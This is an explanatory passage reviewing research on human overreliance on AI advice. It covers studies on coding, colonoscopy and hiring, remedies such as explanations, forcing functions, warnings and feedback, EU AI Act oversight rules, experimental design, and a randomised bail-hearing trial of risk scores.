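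The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percentage points), although the paper gives the difference as 17%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes using the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

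The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them to find errors. They also reported learning more, so in this case their impressions matched the test results.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. Four people who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven people who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, about the same score as the group without AI. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions to understand that code averaged 86%.

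These groups are tiny, and as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people chose how to use the AI. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to stop and learn. An employee who expects to use the library for the next year might use the assistant differently.

It is hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. For the main study, the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked participants not to use outside help, so some of the "unaided" answers in their experiments may have come from AI.

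### Skills that may have faded

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who already had the skill, unlike the programmers and students, who were learning something new. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

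In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

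The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Counting those done with AI, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried as a result, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't explain. The study did not compare these centres with any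 that lacked AI.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. The doctors may have become so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it. Or the patients or working conditions may have changed in ways that lowered the rate both with and without AI.

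Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that people this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in that time. They may instead have got used to the AI's marks and looked less carefully on days without them. A reminder or a few weeks without AI might reverse such a loss of effort. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes that study's results as a "reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

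### The calculator argument

One view is that a lower score on an unaided test is not worrying, because the test measures a skill people no longer need. People have always given up some skills when they got better tools. Many adults would struggle to do long division by hand, for example, but it rarely matters because they have a calculator on their phone.

The argument is sound when the tool is available often enough and the loss without it is small enough. If every task matters equally, letting a skill lapse is worthwhile when

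share of tasks with AI × gain with AI > share of tasks without AI × loss without AI

In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points and lowered exam scores by 5.4. By this formula, the chatbot would raise students' average score if they had it for more than about 28% of their problems (5.4 ÷ 19.1). In the colonoscopy study, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had previously found without it, so if the AI caused the whole change, even having it for every examination wouldn't make up for the loss.

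The formula leaves out what a skill is for. Students practise mathematics to learn it, so higher practice scores are worth little if they learn less. Liu and colleagues make a related point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but which students need to understand before they can learn algebra. This is a good reason to protect children's practice, but the experiments don't test it, because the participants were adults doing short online tasks. An adult who is slightly worse at fractions after copying answers for ten minutes may lose nothing important.

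People also need some skills to check the tool. A calculator is almost never wrong, so its users can manage without being able to verify long division. Someone who relies on an AI to write code still has to notice when the code is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin's AI group had fallen furthest behind in finding errors. Remembering the exact syntax of a command matters less, and Shen and Tamkin left it out of their quiz partly because it is easy to look up.

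More accurate AI strengthens the calculator argument, because people then have fewer errors to catch. The radiologist could safely forget how to calculate a tumour's volume by hand, but she needs to be able to find tumours as long as the hospital relies on her to notice those the software misses. If the software became so reliable that her reading added nothing, she could safely lose that skill too, but the hospital would then have no safety reason to make her check the scans.

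## Whether explanations, warnings and forced first answers reduce overreliance

A remedy for overreliance should make people better at telling good advice from bad. Counting how often people accept wrong advice isn't enough to show this, because the count also falls when they reject more advice of every kind. A fair test also has to measure how often they accept correct advice.

### Explanations that persuade

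Many researchers expected explanations to help people catch an AI's errors, because a reason that makes no sense is a sign that the answer is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions), so people gained little or nothing by copying it blindly.

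Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% without the AI, 89% with its answer and confidence level, and 88% with highlighted text as well. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores in any of the three tasks.

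The average results combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong, because people had become more willing to accept its advice, good or bad. On the book reviews, however, accuracy when the AI was wrong was about 5% better with explanations. Most people could spot those errors unaided, which may have made them warier.

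Explanations may persuade people because a wrong answer can come with as polished an argument as a right one. For the law questions, the researchers took explanations of the right answers from a test-preparation book, and one researcher wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. Participants had to work through the question to find the flaw in a wrong answer's argument.

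Bansal and colleagues also tried presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations like these fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. If people overrely on AI to save effort, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier.

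One study used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error without solving the maze.

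In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced acceptance of wrong exits and raised overall accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues defined overreliance as accepting wrong suggestions, so people could reduce it just by accepting fewer suggestions, right or wrong. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, however, doing that would lose at least four right answers for every one gained. Since accuracy rose, people must have got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

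The form of the explanation also affected overreliance. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") described the same path as the highlighting but was harder to follow, and it did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Raising the payment for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

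Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because people can see whether a highlighted path reaches the exit legally. Highlighting on a chest scan shows where the software found something suspicious, but not whether it is cancer. The blue path is even less typical, because a system that can mark its own illegal move has already detected the error and could correct the answer or show only the evidence.

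An explanation can also be easy to understand without being easy to check. Casolin and colleagues tested several styles of explanation on 274 participants, and none led to better reliance than advice alone. Showing similar cases from the AI's data seemed to make its predictions easier to understand, but people who saw these cases relied more on wrong advice.

Not all the evidence is against ordinary explanations. Casolin and colleagues report that a second group in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment saw explanations and was modestly better at judging when to switch. People in this group switched more often when switching would help, with no significant change in how often they switched when it would hurt.

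### Showing the AI's reasoning

Many current language models reason in text before they answer, and chatbots often display some of this reasoning. It can include doubts and self-corrections, so it might show people where an answer is weak. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

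For each candidate, participants saw ratings for education and experience, decided whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. After 20 candidates, they also received a third rating for each of the next 20. This rating, for personality fit, counted for more than either of the others, and the researchers told participants that the AI did not have it. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, and the other groups also saw a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning. The table shows how often participants' final decisions agreed with the AI, and how much their accuracy rose once they had the third rating.

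| Reasoning shown | Agreement, first 20 candidates (%) | Agreement, last 20 candidates (%) | Rise in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 77.3 | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0 | 81.3 | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7 | 81.7 | 15.0 |

All three groups used the extra rating, but people who saw the AI's reasoning gained less from the rating. They agreed with the AI more than the first group did, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important fact about the candidate. The reasoning therefore made people more likely to agree with the AI without helping them recognise when it was likely to be wrong. The length of the reasoning did not significantly affect agreement.

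The harm was small. Accuracy rose 3.2 points less among people shown extensive reasoning than among those shown none, but part of that gap arose because the first group started with higher accuracy. When people and the AI had the same information, seeing the reasoning slightly improved accuracy, because deferring to the AI was usually right. Agreement with the AI was 2 points higher in that phase. If those extra agreements were the only change, they added at most 2 points of accuracy, so the loss on the last 20 candidates was between 1.2 and 3.2 points. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might trust their own impression of a candidate more.

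### Answering first, waiting or asking

Everyone in the hiring experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but the AI's reasoning still swayed them. Requiring a first answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Such steps come from fields like medicine and aviation, and include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

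*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and then what to replace it with. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. The forcing designs required people to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

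The table covers the first choice, which ingredient to remove. The third column is approximate because it is calculated from the second and fourth.

| Group | Correct, all meals (%) | Correct when the AI was right (%) | Correct when the AI was wrong (%) | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 40 | 49 | – |
| AI shown immediately | 56 | 72 | 8 | 64 |
| AI with forcing | 57 | 67 | 27 | 48 |

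Forcing people to answer first cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points and of right ones by about 5, so they became better at telling the two apart. But when the AI was wrong, they were still far less accurate than people who had never seen its suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the smaller loss on right suggestions offset the gain on wrong ones.

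So whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so the two effects cancel out if the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. The 5-point loss is only a rough estimate, but even a smaller loss would outweigh the gain if the AI were accurate enough.

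The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a first answer to a delay or a button. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest predictions, first answers improved how much people relied on the AI but not their choice of when to rely on it.

Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the averages only partly support this. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. The stronger evidence is that people who liked or trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation could mean that effective designs are unpleasant, or simply that people who trust an AI both enjoy using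 it and copy its mistakes.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success at choosing both the best ingredient to remove and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved at choosing just the ingredient to remove, which was much easier.

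Forcing also takes time. A 30-second delay on each of the radiologist's sixty remaining scans would add half an hour to her shift, unless she could use the wait to read the scan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

### Warnings and nudges

A warning takes little effort to add. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people, using their invented-disease task. In this task, the AI mislabels every image of one kind, and participants later work without it.

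In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but saw no recommendations. The table shows the percentage of critical images (the kind the AI got wrong) that each group misclassified.

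| Experiment | Information about errors | With AI | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| First | "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| First | None | 29 | 19 |
| Second | General warning | 17 | 14 |
| Second | None | 30 | 28 |
| Third | General warning | 32 | 15 |
| Third | None | 35 | 24 |
| Third | General warning, never saw the AI's labels | 4 (alone) | 6 |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings helped people tell wrong labels from right ones. Warned participants followed fewer wrong labels and made about as many mistakes as the others on the remaining images, so they weren't rejecting good advice. But this task made it easy to be selective, because people could see which colour was more common once they had a reason to look. A doctor who had been warned about an AI's errors would still have to work out which of two plausible diagnoses was right.

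The third experiment repeated the second and got a weaker result. While using the AI, warned participants made almost as many errors as unwarned ones, and both groups made about eight times as many as people without AI. After the AI was removed, the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never used it, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people took away with them, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in that phase, so this experiment alone is weak evidence for that conclusion.

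Vicente and Matute also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made the fewest errors, but the difference from those who read "80% correct" was not significant. A warning can also reduce trust in an AI that deserves it. In an experiment by Gaba and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias.

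Nudges are meant to steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without restricting their options. Qazi and colleagues followed their trial of planted diagnostic errors with a 2026 trial of behavioural nudges, in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked with ChatGPT-5.1. Nudges, like warnings, should be judged by whether doctors catch more of the model's errors without discarding more of its correct diagnoses. An average score across all cases can't show this.

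### Learning when the AI errs

Unlike the other remedies, feedback shows people which advice was good. Someone who learns the right answer after each case can find out how accurate the AI is and, if its errors follow a pattern, which cases it tends to get wrong.

Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answers. A typical experiment had one session of 30 trials and no practice. Berger and colleagues then compared how well people did with AI against how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better, both with and without this feedback. A positive figure in the table means that people with AI did better.

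| Conditions | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest difference was between explanations with feedback and explanations without it, estimated at 0.60 (95% credible interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how much to trust the AI.

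This reading is plausible, but only 24 of the 370 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that combined them may have differed in other ways. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants learned after each review whether they were right, and they did better with AI than either people or the AI did alone. But they did just as well without explanations, so the result can't be credited to combining explanations with feedback. The experiment also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which leaves more room for people and AI to do better together. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors in the 2024 analysis one at a time and found that the direction of their result held, but they also call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

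Their comparison also can't show whether feedback helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, because scores could also rise if people followed a better AI more often in every case. In three studies with trial-level data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals, but that is mainly a change in how much they relied on it.

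Experiments in which people saw both good and bad advice give better evidence on whether a remedy helps them tell the two apart. People accepted wrong advice less often and right advice more often when they got feedback, which was combined with rewards in Shaw and Nave's third experiment and given alone in Jones and colleagues' experiments. No other remedy has such direct evidence of improving both.

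Feedback is harder to get outside the laboratory. A radiologist who orders a biopsy learns within days or weeks whether it was a false alarm, but if she accepts the software's all-clear, she may not learn about a missed cancer for years. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A hospital could have radiologists practice on old scans with known outcomes, but it would have to repeat the training whenever an update changed the software's errors.

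### Article 14 and the duty to remain aware

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. As Vicente and Matute describe it, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their strengths and limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI, known as automation bias.

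These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting regulation postponed the deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change the oversight duties. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the changes as mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

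The experiments don't support the idea that knowing an AI makes errors is enough to prevent overreliance. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy copied its mistake on many of the critical images, even though they estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both AI groups said they had noticed errors. Like the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator, people can fail to check a recommendation even when they know they should.

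Awareness may still help when people can check quickly and recognise the right answer, as in Vicente and Matute's first two experiments. Training about automation bias also helped Skitka's students avoid following wrong instructions, but it did not help them notice events the system had not announced. A duty to remain aware is therefore reasonable as one part of oversight, but a provider could display a warning on every screen without changing what users do.

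Article 14's other requirements allow stronger measures, because making a system's errors easy to see also helps people interpret and override its output. However, Vicente and Matute note that the legislation sets no specific criteria for adequate supervision. One possible criterion is performance in practice sessions. For example, a hospital could mix known errors into the software's marks on old scans, then measure how many wrong marks its radiologists reject and how many correct ones they keep.

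## How experiments isolate the effect of a recommendation

A radiologist can read a scan for the first time only once, either with the software's mark or without it. To measure how the mark changed her answer, a researcher has to estimate what she would have answered without it. The main designs differ in where that estimate comes from, and each can mislead in a different way.

### With and without AI

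In the simplest design, researchers give an AI to some people and not to others. If they choose who gets it at random, the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the effect of having access.

If people choose for themselves when to use AI, the comparison can be badly biased. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists who could read each examination in software with or without AI support. Their worklist showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to the other software for the rest. The AI group would therefore have contained fewer cancers even if the AI had not affected how anyone read the examinations, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

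Testing the same people with and without AI removes differences between people, but the order of the sessions can then affect the results. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, where readers judged skeletal maturity from X-rays, everyone worked alone first and with AI at least a week later. The gap helped them forget the images, but they may still have done better in the second session because they had practiced in the first. Having half the readers start with AI would balance out the effect of practice, although using the AI first might influence how those readers later worked alone.

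Random assignment also depends on people being willing to accept either condition. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in a new experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably had the most to gain from AI, so METR expects its estimate of the speed-up to be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

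Even a fair comparison measures only the net effect of right recommendations helping and wrong ones doing damage. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* separates people's behaviour from the AI's accuracy. A second reader reviewed each mammogram after either an AI or a human had given a first opinion. Final accuracy was lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. But second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI.

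### Answering first or seeing the advice at once

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered both before and after seeing the recommendation (a sequential design). Four studies showed the recommendation from the start (a concurrent design), and some used both designs. The review covered only studies that measured appropriate reliance, often with formulas that need an initial answer, so initial answers are probably less common in research on AI advice as a whole.

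*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation. To prove they have read the explanation, they must select the features that the AI highlighted. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again, so researchers can see who switched and on which cases. But the reading check may make participants study the advice more closely than they would outside a laboratory.

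A concurrent design is closer to the way many software tools work, but it doesn't record participants' answers before they see the AI's recommendation. A separate group therefore has to judge the same cases without the AI for comparison.

Asking people for an answer before they see advice may itself change how they use the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, while the other eight gave their own first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. Those who saw the AI's assessments from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for the others. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, they were also more accurate than the others when the AI was right (96% against 94%) but less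 accurate when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%).

The group that answered first changed only 70 of its 10,560 assessments, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The comparison suggests that these radiologists would have followed the AI more often if they had seen it from the start, although the evidence is modest because there were so few participants. Without the comparison, a sequential experiment would suggest that they mostly ignored the AI.

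Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just above and just below the 60% confidence at which the AI began flagging them. Findings this close to the cut-off should closely resemble each other. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of findings with confidence between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%, a rise of 28 percentage points. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the AI, and rarely changed their answers afterwards, the share rose by 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Some of the 28-point rise therefore probably came from the findings themselves, and the 13-point difference between the two groups is a safer estimate of the effect of seeing the flags from the start.

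The effect of order also depends on what people see. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries changed people's ratings more when shown before user reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that answering first did not reduce overreliance when the AI then explained why the person's choice was worse. The researchers suspect that this direct rebuttal was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

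Most experiments also deliver the recommendation whether or not people want it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) instead let participants in some rounds try to get a personal AI's advice by entering a code of 4 to 10 characters within 8 or 10 seconds. Those who tried and ran out of time wanted the advice but didn't receive it, so researchers can study the decision to seek advice separately from the effect of receiving it.

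### Advice that is wrong on purpose

An AI's real mistakes are often too rare to study, and they may occur on difficult cases where people also do badly. Suppose radiologists are right on 90% of scans when the software is right and on 60% when it is wrong. The difference might come entirely from the difficulty of the scans. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning right and wrong advice to the same cases, as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles. If some people also judge those cases without advice, researchers can separately measure how much right advice helps and how much wrong advice hurts.

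*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI wrongly marked something harmless, inexperienced readers found nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers found nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This experiment shows how readers judged the same images without the wrong marks, which Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment does not.

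The figures imply that the AI was wrong on about half of the scans, which would be unusual in practice. If people accept 40% of wrong marks, they will make 200 errors per 1,000 scans when half the marks are wrong, but only 8 when 2% are wrong. The 40% might also change with the AI's error rate. People who see many errors may become more careful, in which case the experiment would understate how readily they accept rare ones. They may also learn to ignore the AI altogether.

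The timing of errors may also matter. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) varied whether the first three of ten suggested labels were correct, because the researchers expected people to form a lasting impression early. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust. If the first suggestions had been wrong, the radiologists might have followed fewer of the later wrong ones.

Researchers who plant errors often simulate the AI, as 7 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. This gives them full control, but they may invent mistakes that no real system would make. For example, the unsafe doses in the intensive-care experiment were deliberately extreme.

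The participants are often unlike real users too. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and about half listed this as a limitation. Novices are easier to recruit (the studies averaged 309 participants), but someone who can't judge a case has less reason to overrule an AI than a professional does.

### What participants earn and what they report

Many participants are paid workers from online platforms, so how researchers pay them can affect how carefully they check advice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions that used such workers. Of these, 88 described the payment, and 47 offered both base pay and a bonus. Most of the others paid only a fixed amount or rate. Someone paid a flat fee for the whole task earns the most per hour by copying every recommendation, so a high rate of copying may reflect the pay more than the AI.

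A small bonus may not be enough to change this. Suppose participants earn 5 cents for each right answer, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a 30-second check catches every error. Each check then earns an extra half cent on average, or 60 cents an hour. Larger rewards make checking more worthwhile, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, but they can't reproduce a doctor's concern for a patient. Kaur and colleagues point out that money can replace the supposed stakes of the decision as people's main motive.

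Experiments need to observe what people do, because questionnaire answers can differ from behaviour. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed supplemented their behavioural measures with ratings, for example of trust or confidence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people's reliance rose as tasks became more complex and uncertain, but their trust stayed the same. It also cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label didn't change their accuracy or reliance.

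### Records of how people decide

Records of what people did before answering can help researchers tell whether someone who accepted a wrong recommendation had checked it carefully or had not looked at the evidence.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Whether people answered too fast to have checked | A quick answer may reflect skill, and a slow one a break |
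| Information opened | Whether people had the evidence on their screen | They may open a document without reading it |
| Eye movements | What people looked at and for how long | They may look at a tumour without recognising it |
| Chat logs | Whether people asked for answers, hints or reasons | The logs miss thinking and tools outside the chat |
| Thinking aloud | Which reasons people considered | Having to speak may make them think more carefully |

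Time is the easiest measure to record, but it needs careful handling. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, even though the groups used the AI differently. Individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six. The researchers excluded readings longer than 15 minutes, about 3% of the total, because they assumed the radiologists had taken a break. METR found time records unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

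Researchers can also ask participants for their reasons. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants explained each choice in writing, so the researchers could trace how participants had used the information. But people may write a justification that played no part in their decision, and having to write one may make them check more carefully. Raees and Papangelis observe that studies often try to make people engage more with advice but barely measure whether they do.

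### Tests without the AI

Ideally, participants take one test before using the AI and another after it is removed, and a control group that never has the AI takes both tests. If the AI group's average score rises from 60 to 66 and the control group's from 60 to 72, the AI group has improved, but probably by 6 points less than it would have without the AI.

People may remember answers from the first test, so the two tests should use different questions of equal difficulty, and researchers should randomize which set comes first. They also have to check that similar numbers of people drop out of both groups.

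Paying some participants for right answers on the unaided tests would help show whether a lower score comes from lost ability or lack of effort.

### A trial in bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether someone can go free on a signed promise to return to court (a signature bond) or must deposit money (cash bail). In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a randomised trial of showing risk scores to the judge. They believe it was the first trial of its kind. The scores are based on age and criminal history and rate the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula turns them into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

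The preliminary data covered 1,891 cases. The judge ordered a signature bond in 74.4% of cases with the scores and 74.8% without them. There were hints that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who posed a higher risk, but only 400 cases involved women.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the scores were available and 58% when they weren't. Low scores made decisions more lenient, so an overall average can hide such shifts.

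Even so, about the same share of people committed a new crime with the scores (28%) as without them (27%), and missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly. Danser and colleagues suspect that the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people, in which case even excellent advice could hardly have improved these outcomes. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude from a wider review that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

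Researchers have a harder time telling whether the scores led to better decisions, because they see only what happened under the decision the judge made. If someone has to post bail and commits no crime, the bail may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can still estimate the difference in errors between the two groups, though not the number of errors in each.

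| Per 1,000 cases | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Because the assignment was effectively random, about the same share of each group would have committed no crime on a signature bond. With the scores, 7 more of these people per 1,000 cases received one, so about 7 fewer must have had to post bail unnecessarily. Also, 11 fewer people per 1,000 cases received a signature bond and then committed a crime. The total reduction of about 18 errors per 1,000 cases is well within the range expected by chance. With slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, although the judge's agreement with the recommendations rose from about 70% to 75.5%.

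This calculation assumes that the scores affected people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Imai and colleagues also estimated how the scores affected decisions about people whom detention would have kept from committing a crime. For that, they had to assume that their data included everything relevant that the judge knew. But the judge sometimes also heard about a person's job and family, so they tested how sensitive their results were to missing information.

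### When earlier advice affects later decisions

The bail trial compared cases with and without scores, but the same judge decided both kinds. A judge who regularly sees the scores may learn what they are based on and start to judge the cases without scores in the same way. If so, those cases no longer show what the judge would have done if they had never seen the scores. Imai and colleagues found no evidence of this, but acknowledged that their test might have missed it.

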